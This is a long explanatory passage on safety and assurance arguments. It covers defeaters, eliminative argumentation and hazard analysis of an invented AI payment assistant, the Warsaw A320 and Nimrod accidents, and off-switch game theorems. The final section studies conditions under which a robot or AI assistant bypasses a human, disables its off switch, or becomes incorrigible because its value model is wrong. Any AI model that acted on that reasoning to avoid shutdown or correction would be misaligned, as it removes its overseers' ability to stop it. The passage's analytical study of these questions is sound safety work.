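Logically the side-claim is one more narrower claim. Bloomfield and Rushby draw it separately because its job is to make the others sufficient.

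Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example by the safety researcher Michael Holloway, in which a teenager, Jon, asks his father whether his friend Tim can drive him to a game. The father wants an argument that Tim is a safe driver, and is given four claims: Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accident, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that would make him drive less safely than usual. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether these are the most important topics and whether they are sufficient. They recommend that people who know the subject develop a separate theory of how safely young men drive, with statistics and risk factors. The argument about Tim can then cite this theory, with side-claims that it is credible and applies to him.

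The developer of an AI payment assistant could borrow a list of common payment frauds from auditors instead of inventing one, but auditors compiled that list by watching people, so it may omit mistakes that only an AI would make. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be infeasible to discover after the fact why an AI component has its claimed properties, because such components lack the structure and design that could explain them.

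Assurance 2.0 also lets anybody record a doubt, called a defeater, against any part of the argument. Every claim is marked true, false or unsupported. A claim with an unresolved defeater becomes unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it.

Suppose a clerk in the finance department remembers a common fraud and attaches this defeater to the side-claim about the four properties:

*Defeater 1. A fraudster emails the company in a supplier's name and says that the supplier has changed banks. The assistant updates its records, and the next payment goes to the fraudster.*

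The assistant treated the email as information, so it took no instructions from an outsider. The invoice was genuine and matched an order, and nobody told the assistant to stop. If the invoice was for less than $1,000, the assistant did not need to ask a manager either, so all four properties held and this is an uncovered case.

The defeater makes the top claim unsupported, but not false. As Bloomfield and colleagues explain, marking it false would be denying the antecedent, the fallacy of inferring "if not A, then not B" from "if A, then B". The assistant may still be safe, for example because the bank rejects payments when the name and account number don't match. We can conclude that a system is unsafe because a condition fails only if we know the condition is necessary, and a sufficiency argument doesn't establish that.

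The authors now have three options:

- They can refute the defeater, for instance by showing that the bank does check names.
- They can accept that it is correct and change the assistant or the argument.
- They can leave it as a residual doubt, after assessing its likelihood and consequences and recording why they consider the risk acceptable.

A doubt about completeness sometimes shows that the top claim was too vague. In an example by Bloomfield and colleagues, an electrician argues that a new light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. A defeater to the side-claim that these are the only cases is that any of the three could work now but fail soon. The bulb is an LED, which refutes that worry for the bulb, but nobody has evidence about the switch or the wiring, so the top claim remains unsupported. The remedy is to redefine "OK" to include working for a specified time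 and argue separately about the present and the future.

Authors can stop looking for missing conditions when the argument is indefeasible, meaning they are confident that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision. Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* gives a strict version, in which no new information would make us revise our opinion, and a more realistic one, in which we "cannot imagine any such information". A team that imagines fewer problems will meet the realistic version sooner, so Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to search for defeaters systematically and outside reviewers to look as well. The project behind *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) held workshops for this purpose. The search also has to continue after release, when new threats appear. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends investigating the most significant defeaters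 first.

### Eliminative argumentation

Eliminative argumentation is mainly a search for doubts. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that we establish a scientific theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. Goodenough and colleagues apply it to engineering. They use Pollock's rebutting and undercutting defeaters and add undermining defeaters, which cast doubt on the evidence itself. For example, the logs from the test office may come from an earlier version of the assistant. The clerk's defeater is undercutting, because the fraud can happen while all four properties hold.

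To use the method, an engineer writes a claim and asks what would make it false. The engineer then looks for evidence that rules out each answer, asks what could be wrong with that evidence, and states the rule for inferring the claim from it. Next, the engineer asks when each rule would fail. The answers are new defeaters, and the engineer repeats the process.

Goodenough and colleagues examine the claim that the keypad's markings are unambiguous. An expert review found no ambiguities, and the logs of user trials show no errors. The review would be irrelevant if the design had changed since, and unconvincing if the reviewers had worked badly. The logs could be inaccurate, and even accurate logs would mean little if there had been too few trials, or if the users or the conditions had been untypical. They call these six doubts defeaters. They eliminate four, leaving the doubts about whether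 the users and the conditions were typical, and write the result as 4|6, read "four out of six". The notation counts eliminated doubts, so it does not mean that the claim has a two-thirds probability of being true.

An engineer could in principle keep raising doubts forever, but in practice stops at a claim or defeater that is "sufficiently obvious that no further doubts are credible" and marks it as needing no more argument. The standard is stricter for a rule of inference. According to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024), marking a rule "Is OK" means that it is a tautology, with a premise equivalent to its conclusion. The rule "If the assistant has the four properties, its wrong payments will total less than $50,000" is not a tautology, so its author can't simply mark it OK.

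Counting answered doubts can give a misleadingly high score. An engineer can raise the score by listing trivial variations of a doubt that is already answered, and a team that has thought of only one doubt gets a perfect 1|1 by answering it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reasons, assumptions and severity for each doubt, or "defeater". This record matters most when someone dismisses a defeater. For example, if the developer dismissed several possible frauds because "a manager would notice", the cards would show which dismissals to reconsider when the company stops using managers for approvals.

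Authors can also plan for evidence they don't have yet. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) set out rules for how much confidence different combinations of evidence justify. For a small sorting program, inspecting and testing the code gives moderate confidence that it has no defects, and adding a formal proof would raise that to high confidence. Similarly, the company could let the assistant pay only small invoices until bank statements from its first month are available.

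Replacing claims with doubts still leaves the problem of completeness. Diemert and colleagues acknowledge that it only changes the question from whether the narrower claims fully support the top claim to "Have all doubts been identified?" They propose justifying the search for doubts, for example by arguing that experienced people used a systematic method, and telling the decision-makers that some doubt remains.

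Practitioners who have tried eliminative argumentation speak well of it. Between 2010 and 2016, BlackBerry QNX used GSN and a probability model to prepare six safety cases for its operating system for safety-critical products, and all six satisfied the auditors. The company used eliminative argumentation for its 2018 certification and reports that this appears to make the case "more honest". That is the company's own impression, and a count of the real gaps that the earlier cases had missed would make it more persuasive.

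### Starting from the system

The clerk happened to remember a fraud. Engineers also have methods that would lead someone to it who had never heard of it.

In the 1990s the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave formulated a rule for deciding whether a specification is good enough:

Domain assumptions + specification must entail the requirement.

The requirement is what should be true in the world, here that money goes only to suppliers to whom the company owes it. The specification describes what the machine does with its inputs and outputs. Domain assumptions are facts about the world that the machine relies on but doesn't control.

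All four of the developer's properties belong to the specification. They are about emails, records, approvals and commands to the bank, whereas the requirement is about suppliers and debts. The assistant never meets a supplier, so something has to connect what it can read to what is true. At least three assumptions do this:

- The account number on file belongs to the supplier.
- The orders on file are real.
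- A manager who approves a payment has checked it.

Defeater 1 is a way the first assumption could be false. Software can fail in this way even when it meets its specification. For example, an airliner overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 because its braking logic relied on signs of landing that came too late on the wet surface.

Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* reviews work by Haley and colleagues, who divide security arguments along similar lines. An outer argument proves that the system meets its security requirement if certain claims about people and equipment are true. Inner arguments support those claims in ordinary language. In their example, the system shows personnel data only to people with valid credentials, and an inner argument has to establish that only members of the personnel department get credentials. One recorded rebuttal is that a member of the department may be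 dishonest. Some of their industrial partners wanted to skip the outer argument, but Haley and colleagues replied that it identifies the assumptions to test.

The Jackson and Zave rule shows where assumptions are needed, but engineers still have to think of ways for things to go wrong. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) prompts them with guide words. Chemical engineers at the British company ICI developed the method in the 1960s. A team goes through a plant diagram and combines each flow with words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". For "no flow" in a coolant pipe, the team asks what could stop the coolant and what would happen then.

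The payment assistant sends money instead of coolant. "Other than" suggests money going to somebody other than the supplier, which leads to Defeater 1. "No" suggests an unpaid supplier, which the precise top claim ignores because it covers only wrong payments, so the company should check that it meant to leave this out. "More" produces something new:

*Defeater 2. A supplier sends the same invoice twice, and the assistant pays it twice.*

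Both copies match the order on file, so the second payment breaches none of the four properties.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT, examines who controls what in a system. The analyst first states the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draws the controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be hazardous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the analyst works out why a controller might do any of these.

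In the company, the manager gives the assistant the command "approve". Giving it is hazardous when the account number is wrong. A manager might do so because of what the approval request shows:

*Defeater 3. The approval request shows the supplier's name and the amount but not the account number, so the manager approves a payment to a fraudster.*

Every part of the system works as designed here, because the assistant asks for approval and the manager answers in good faith. An analysis limited to component failures might therefore miss this case. The case also makes Defeater 1 much worse. To take $50,000, a fraudster would need at least fifty payments of $1,000 if managers caught every false account number, but only two payments of $25,000 if managers never see the number.

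### Repairing or narrowing the claim

The developer could repair the argument by adding three properties. The assistant would pay only into accounts that the finance staff have confirmed by phoning the supplier on a number already on file. It would pay each order only once. Its approval requests would show the account number and whether that number has changed.

The list now has seven properties, and the side-claim is that every wrong payment would breach at least one of them. This is more credible than the original side-claim, which failed three challenges that the new one withstands. But it is still a claim that the list is complete, and the next reviewer may notice that a dishonest employee could create a false order, which would make the second of the three domain assumptions false.

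The company could instead limit what the assistant can do. It could open a separate account with no overdraft, put no more than $40,000 into it over the three months, and give the assistant access to no other account. Wrong payments would then total at most $40,000 whatever caused them, including frauds that nobody has thought of, so the argument would no longer need a complete list of causes. It would need a new side-claim that the assistant can't spend money from anywhere else, and the company could check much of this by asking the bank who has authority over each account.

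Bloomfield and Rushby suggest this approach of placing hard-to-understand components in an architecture where they need little or no trust. The drawback is that the company must settle its large invoices some other way. The new side-claim can also fail, for instance if a clerk tops up the account whenever it runs low, or if the assistant persuades a colleague to pay from another account. The developer should narrow the top claim to match: "with this account, the assistant's wrong payments will total no more than $40,000 over the next three months". The four original properties are still useful because they reduce ordinary losses, but the narrower claim doesn't depend on them.

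### The dispute over formal arguments

If a safety argument should be deductive, one option is to write it in symbols and have a computer check it. Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, holds that the argument's reasoning should approach the standards of mathematical proof, even though its evidence is uncertain. In related papers, Rushby suggests that software could check the logic, leaving people free to judge the evidence. A reviewer could also delete an assumption and see whether the conclusion still follows.

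In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon looked for evidence that formalisation helps by searching four digital libraries, which yielded 72 candidate papers, and selecting the 20 that proposed formal safety or security arguments. None gave substantial evidence that formalisation is beneficial, or even that it addresses a problem practitioners have. Graydon credits only Rushby with saying candidly that the benefit was a hypothesis to test.

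A computer checks the form of an argument, not its meaning. Graydon illustrates this with a short program containing two true premises, that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers. A person sees at once that "bank" has two meanings, but the program uses one symbol for both and so derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river.

Such mistakes seem to be the more common kind. In an earlier review of three real safety arguments, Greenwell and colleagues found 45 fallacies of seven kinds. The most common, with 16 cases, was giving reasons inappropriate to the claim. Graydon finds that none of the seven kinds is strictly formal and argues that a proof checker alone could not eliminate any of them.

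A checker would catch the converse error in its simplest form. But the developer can make the proof pass by adding the rule "if the assistant has the four properties, it is safe", even though nobody has learned anything about payment fraud.

Many of the managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors who use safety arguments don't read formal logic. Graydon also worries that if symbols lead them to misunderstand the system, formalisation could cause more errors than it prevents. Graydon proposes measuring how well such readers understand formal and informal versions of an argument, and comparing how long reviewers take when they do and don't have to look for formal fallacies.

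The survey shows a lack of evidence for formalisation, but it doesn't show that formalisation fails. One person selected the papers, and several of them only set out rules for how the boxes in a diagram may connect. The 45 fallacies come from just three arguments.

The survey's findings are also less relevant to Assurance 2.0 than to symbolic proofs. Graydon distinguishes three meanings of "formal": fixed rules for building an argument, symbols in place of words, and deductive steps. Assurance 2.0 has fixed rules and calls for deductive steps, but its claims are written in ordinary language. Its software checks whether the parts of a case fit together and which claims are still open. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) goes further and analyses Assurance 2.0 cases with an automated reasoning engine.

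One of Graydon's objections does apply to deductive steps in ordinary language. Suppose someone argues that the engineers have dealt with every hazard because they searched adequately and dealt with every hazard they found. We can make this deductive by changing the first premise to "the engineers found every hazard". Graydon says this would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction", because the evidence for the new premise is still only that they searched adequately.

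Bloomfield and Rushby can agree and reply that moving the gap is worthwhile. In the original argument, a reader could go from "every hazard they found" to "every hazard" without noticing. In the revised one, "the engineers found every hazard" is a separate claim that somebody has to support, and the clerk who remembers a fraud knows which claim it bears on. This is a good reason to write side-claims in plain language. Experiments would have to show whether reviewers who read them find more missing conditions, and Graydon's survey found none that had tested this.

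Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined twelve methods for calculating numerical confidence in an argument and got implausible results from all of them by changing the methods' own published examples. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore calculate confidence only after judging the argument sound, and mainly to decide where more work is needed.

### Why no notation can certify a list of hazards

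A notation can ensure that the argument includes the claim "we have found every hazard", but only knowledge of the system and the world can show that the claim is true. Bloomfield and Rushby would support it with evidence that a diligent team used a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. They concede that no hazard analysis can be declared perfect, and that an argument over hazards therefore establishes only that "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe", which is weaker than showing that the system is safe in all circumstances.

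The hazard analyses are complete only with respect to their diagrams. If the payment system has five flows and the team uses seven guide words, the team can prove that it discussed all 35 combinations. But if nobody drew the flow of new orders into the company's records, none of those combinations will lead the team to the employee who creates false orders. Similarly, if a controller is missing from the diagram in STPA, the team won't examine its commands.

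Bloomfield and Rushby judge a hazard analysis by the method's track record, the reasons for thinking it works, and how carefully people applied it, rather than by the number of hazards found. HAZOP has a long record in chemical plants, where engineers know what pipes and valves do, but a short one with AI assistants, so applying it to an assistant with the same care gives less assurance.

Two teams that search for hazards independently can use the overlap between their lists to estimate roughly how many hazards both have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 hazards and the other finds 10, with 8 on both lists. The second team found 8 of the first team's 12, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the hazards, there are about 15 in total, and the two teams together have found 14. If only 3 hazards were on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of about 40, of which the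 teams would have found 19.

The method assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the teams don't share blind spots. But teams have often read the same incident reports and learned the same methods, so they tend to find the same hazards and miss the same ones. A large overlap is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete, though a small one is still a good reason to keep looking.

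## What industrial safety cases and accidents show

The payment assistant and its gaps are invented. Researchers who have read industrial safety cases and investigators who have traced accidents to their causes have found evidence that real safety arguments also leave out conditions.

### Faults that reviewers found on paper

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues counted the 45 fallacies that Graydon cites. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without expert knowledge of the field could follow. Two are about European air traffic: a plan to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them, and a preliminary study for a single safety case covering the whole airspace. The third is about storing radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland.

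Two of the researchers read each case separately and noted every step that seemed faulty, then agreed on which objections were sound. They judged only the reasoning, not the safety of the systems.

| Safety case | Pages reviewed | Reviewer A found | Reviewer B found | Both found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 9 | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 22 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
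| Whole airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| All three | 33 | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

Only 8 of the 45 fallacies were on both reviewers' lists. The overlap method for estimating missed hazards would put the total at about 88 fallacies, so the reviewers would have missed about as many as they found. Part of the disagreement arose because one faulty step recurs in the vertical separation case, accounting for 15 of the 45 fallacies, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few times. If we leave out all fallacies of that kind, the reviewers found 29 out of an estimated 60, which is still only about half. But the method assumes that the reviewers agreed on what a fallacy is, and they sometimes didn't. In the vertical separation case, each marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, but they had no passage in common.

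Seven of the 45 fallacies amount to a missing condition. Five are omissions of key evidence, and two are fallacies of composition, which means inferring that a system has a property because its parts have it. Both fallacies of composition are in the whole-airspace study. One of its arguments goes through Europe area by area and the other relies on common rules, but neither covers what happens between areas, such as when one controller hands an aircraft over to the next. That handover could break the rules even if every area followed them. Both reviewers caught this mistake, which is the same as inferring that a team of AI agents is safe because each member is.

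The reviewers found the radioactive waste case the most convincing, although its authors claim that the site will meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years. A panel of experts chose which scenarios to analyse, but the authors don't say which ones it rejected or why. They also explicitly assume that people who might disturb the waste in future will have today's technology or moderate improvements on it. Greenwell and colleagues concede that it is hard to see how anyone could avoid this assumption.

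Greenwell and colleagues then combined five general lists of fallacies into a list of 33 for safety arguments, in eight categories. They left out formal fallacies, including the converse error (textbooks call it affirming the consequent), because software can check purely deductive arguments. But few safety arguments are purely deductive, and an engineer can easily make the converse error in ordinary prose. A reviewer using the list would have to catch the converse error as an omission of key evidence. An earlier version of the work, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Holloway and Knight, 2005), demonstrated the taxonomy on the same three cases that had inspired it, which is a weak test of how well it fits other cases.

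A later survey looked for any kind of doubt, not just faulty reasoning. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, searched twenty years of papers for safety arguments with recorded defeaters. Together with their own team's work on small drones, this gave them six arguments from ten papers. They sorted the defeaters into seven categories, which they illustrate with drones:

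| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | Someone argues that the drone is safe because it has a collision avoidance system |
| Context | The wind is stronger than expected and drains the battery |
| Validity of evidence | The tests that set the maximum wind speed did not include turbulence |
| Requirements | The diagnostics do not check the communications system |
| Structure | A short circuit damages the transmitter, and there is no backup |
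| Adversaries | Somebody jams the communications |
| Uncertainty | An unforeseen phenomenon makes the drone misidentify obstacles |

Gohar and colleagues label the first example "Confusion of Necessary and Sufficient Conditions", so their taxonomy includes the converse error by name. It also has entries for missing requirements and unknown hazards. They don't report the number of defeaters or the share that concerns missing conditions, but they have published the defeaters, so others can count them. The share would depend heavily on what one counted as a missing condition. For example, a damaged transmitter with no backup is in the category for structure, but it is also an uncovered case if nobody listed a backup among the conditions.

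The last example is as empty as McCarthy's "unless something prevents it", and gives a reviewer no hint of where to look.

Gohar and colleagues also excluded papers with partial safety cases but no defeaters from their sample, although they often came across such papers. Their taxonomy therefore describes the doubts that people wrote down, and can't show how many safety cases nobody challenged.

### Following every required step

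Engineers often argue that a system is safe because they developed it as an industry standard prescribes. In this process-based argument, they go through the standard's phases and tasks and cite evidence for each, such as a design document or the qualifications of the person responsible.

Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez, in *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*, acknowledge that process-based arguments can't ensure that the evidence is sufficient. They wrote software that compares a list of requirements with a model of the development process and reports each requirement that lacks evidence. Their example is a plan for developing the software that controls a satellite's orientation and orbit. The check found enough evidence of skills for three of the five roles. It found no evidence that the control engineer had a university degree or experience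 with three software tools, or that the development team's leader had any relevant skill. Once engineers supply the missing evidence or a reason for leaving it out, the software generates an argument that Ul Muram and colleagues describe as free from fallacies of omitted key evidence.

More exactly, the argument has evidence for everything on the list. The European space standard they used doesn't specify the skills each role needs, so they took the software architect's skills from a railway standard and those for the other roles from industrial requirements. If they had relied on the space standard alone, the software would have had no list of skills to check and would not have flagged missing evidence of a team leader's skills.

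Even with a perfect list of steps, the argument needs the premise "if the engineers follow every step, the system is safe". Qualified people can follow a procedure and produce the wrong design. A small part of the vertical separation case neglects this possibility. It gives four reasons to think the design of the pilots' training is valid, but three of them are only that somebody has specified some part of the training.

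Following a standard would be good evidence of safety if systems built to that standard had seldom failed. Holloway and Johnson, in *Reducing Our Ignorance*, report that experts on software safety disagree about how much confidence following a standard justifies. They write that for any particular standard, one can probably find respected people who would answer "none at all" and others who would answer "beyond a reasonable doubt".

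### The Airbus at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. A pilot and a passenger died. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the rules by which the aircraft's automatic systems decided that it was on the ground:

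- The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift after landing, open if both main shock absorbers are compressed or the wheels on both main landing gears are turning faster than 72 knots.
- The thrust reversers, which turn the engines' thrust forwards, work only if both main shock absorbers are compressed.

Compressing a shock absorber takes a load of at least 6,300 kg. The pilots could not override either rule.

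Ground spoilers and reversers are dangerous in the air, so a good rule has to satisfy this condition:

If the signals are present, the aircraft is on the ground.

But to stop in time, the aircraft also needs the converse:

If the aircraft is on the ground, the signals are present.

At Warsaw the second statement was false for about nine seconds. Earlier arrivals had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots came in about 20 knots faster than usual. They also banked right against the crosswind, which put the aircraft down on its right wheels. The extra speed kept so much of its weight on the wings that the left shock absorber did not compress. The pilots felt the right wheels touch and thought that they had landed properly, but the systems did not detect the landing.

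The right wheels touched the runway 770 metres from its start, but the left landing gear didn't register the landing until 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers began to work only then, with 1,275 metres of runway left, and the wheel brakes took about four seconds more. Much of the harm from the wet surface came at this stage, when the tyres slid on the water. The wet surface was therefore only part of the reason the signals came too late to save the aircraft.

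In Jackson and Zave's terms, the second statement is a domain assumption. A single landing refuted it, even though the investigators found that the aircraft had been in working order.

A rough estimate suggests that the aircraft might have stopped on the runway if the systems had responded without delay. It slowed by about 2.1 metres per second every second during the rollout. At that rate, it would have needed about 1,820 metres to stop from its speed when the right wheels touched down, and it had 2,030 metres left. That margin is small for a runway covered in water.

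The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident and said the design limited what the crew could do. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, above the limit of 10, and the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. Three of the four main tyres were badly worn. The signal rule was thus a cause in Mackie's sense, and changing any of several other conditions might also have prevented the crash.

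The commission recommended that Airbus consider letting pilots use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency regardless of the signals. This would cover the Warsaw case but weaken the protection against using them in the air, because it relies on pilots to judge whether they have landed, which the pilots at Warsaw had misjudged.

Ladkin, in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, later translated the crew manual's description of the braking systems into a formal notation and found that this helped to identify ambiguities and omissions. This counts in favour of formalisation, for which Graydon found little evidence.

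### The Nimrod safety case

Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to the review's summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct.

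The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had done most of the work on it but left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of these was Hazard H73, a fire caused by the duct. BAE Systems did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left unresolved. The Ministry of Defence's project team accepted the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved it without reading any of them. The project team later classified H73 as "Tolerable".

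The main failure here was that nobody had dealt with all the listed hazards, as anyone who read the reports could have seen. This differs from a missing condition, because the argument would have failed even if the list had been complete and dealing with every hazard on it would have made the aircraft safe.

But the list was also incomplete. Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, which uses the Nimrod as a warning, explains that the safety case's authors overlooked a valve just in front of the compartment where the fire started. During refuelling, fuel could escape from this valve, run back along the outside of the aircraft and get in again further back. People who worked with Nimrods had already seen this happen. The manual also identifies several false statements about the hazards that the authors did consider:

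| What the authors wrote | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the outside of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and did not cover some parts |
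| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

A flight engineer or a mechanic could have corrected most of these errors, much as the finance clerk pointed out the missing fraud. But the people who flew and maintained the Nimrods had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But the manufacturer had fitted the permanent refuelling system only in about 1989, and the air force began using the aircraft much more heavily in the late 1990s. So much of the 30-year record was evidence about a different design or a lighter workload.

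The review led to reforms. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, lists a dozen common faults of military safety cases. One is that auditors check the process and not the substance, which is also the weakness of process-based arguments. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told an earlier inquiry that auditors seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate. Another is that safety case writers set out to argue that the system is safe when they should look for ways it might not be. Haddon-Cave warns that Goal Structuring Notation can encourage this, because the top goal is already the desired answer, and recalls diagrams yards long.

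Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable, but recommends calling them "Risk Cases" and giving the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major role in writing them. The engineers John McDermid and Tim Kelly had suggested arguing that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe". This claim is more modest, but it still requires a search for unknown risks. Involving mechanics and crews helps that search more than changing the name does. In a December 2009 statement titled *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of the 84 recommendations.

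### Why these records give no failure rate

Finding out how often gaps in safety arguments lead to harm would require comparing the rate of harm among systems whose arguments had gaps with the rate among systems whose arguments had none. Greenwell and colleagues counted the gaps in three safety cases, two of them preliminary, but did not follow the systems afterwards. Accident investigators start from the harm and work backwards, so their findings don't provide this comparison either.

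Working backwards from accidents can be badly misleading. Suppose 1,000 systems have safety cases, 900 of the cases are missing a condition, and 1% of the systems have an accident whether or not a condition is missing. Investigators would look into ten accidents and find a missing condition in nine. Missing conditions would seem to cause accidents, although in this example they make no difference.

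Greenwell and colleagues reason that if an unanticipated event causes a failure, the safety case must have been defective, because it assessed only the risk from anticipated events. Every surprising accident therefore reveals a missing condition, however good the safety case was by the standards of its time. Software examples such as Knight Capital's trading losses in 2012 and CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 are similarly selective, because they became well known only after something went wrong.

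Holloway and Johnson call for retrospective studies of how well existing methods and standards have worked in practice. To study missing conditions, researchers could collect old safety cases and have reviewers mark the gaps without knowing which systems later failed. But companies have legal and business reasons to keep these documents secret. Serious accidents are also rare, so researchers would need hundreds of cases or would have to count near misses too, such as the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004.

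## What theorems about safe AI assume

A mathematical proof can show that a list of safety conditions is complete, whereas accident records can only show that a list was incomplete. If a theorem's assumptions are true of an AI system, its conclusion is too, so no uncovered case can arise. The developer still has to find out whether the assumptions are true of the real system and the people around it.

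### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. A machine that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The robot in their game instead aims at whatever is best for one human, and only the human knows how good or bad its proposed action would be. The robot has three options:

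- It can act at once and bypass the human.
- It can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot estimates that the action is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth

0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4

If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, because the human stops the action exactly when it would do harm. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

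Real people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone, and should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of waiting for a human with any pattern of errors. If the human makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

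0.6 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 5 × e = 2.4 − 4.4e

The value of waiting falls below 0.4, the value of acting at once, when e exceeds 5/11, or about 45%. The kind of error also matters. If a nervous human switches the robot off every time, waiting is worth 0. The robot would then bypass the human, even though that human never lets a harmful action through.

Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +4. By its own estimate, acting at once and waiting for a perfect human are both worth 4, so it gains nothing by waiting. If the human errs 1% of the time, waiting is worth only 3.96, so the robot acts at once. It would do this even if the action were really worth −5, because it calculates with its own estimate.

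*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, the robot's uncertainty is necessary for it to leave the switch alone. Uncertainty is not sufficient, though. With the original estimates, the robot is uncertain but would still bypass a human who decided by tossing a coin, because waiting would be worth only 0.2.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it more deferential but less useful. They also point out that in their game the robot can learn about the action's value only from the human. A robot that could disable the switch and then learn the value some other way would get 2.4 however often the human erred, which is more than it would get by waiting for a human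 who ever makes a mistake.

The theorem also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an AI assistant has code for deleting some files. Only the human knows which operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

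| Computer runs | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs version 1.0 code without asking and waits only when it has version 2.0 code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the best policy sometimes bypasses the human, even though the human is perfectly rational and has the same goals as the assistant. Garber and colleagues also find that in some games, obvious remedies such as giving the human more information, or the assistant less, make the assistant defer less often.

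### When the robot's model is wrong

The off-switch game belongs to a general framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The robot in the game may not know how much the human values the action, but it has the correct list of possible values and the correct probability for each. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer writes that list incorrectly.

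In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth +2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that the programmer got a sign wrong, in which case the robot's formula values the risky action at +2 or +54. The faulty robot is still uncertain about what the human wants, but it takes the risky action whatever the human says, because both values are higher than 1. The error coincides with the −50 case 5% of the time, for an average loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The other 95% of cases can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the human loses on average even with the best possible instructions.

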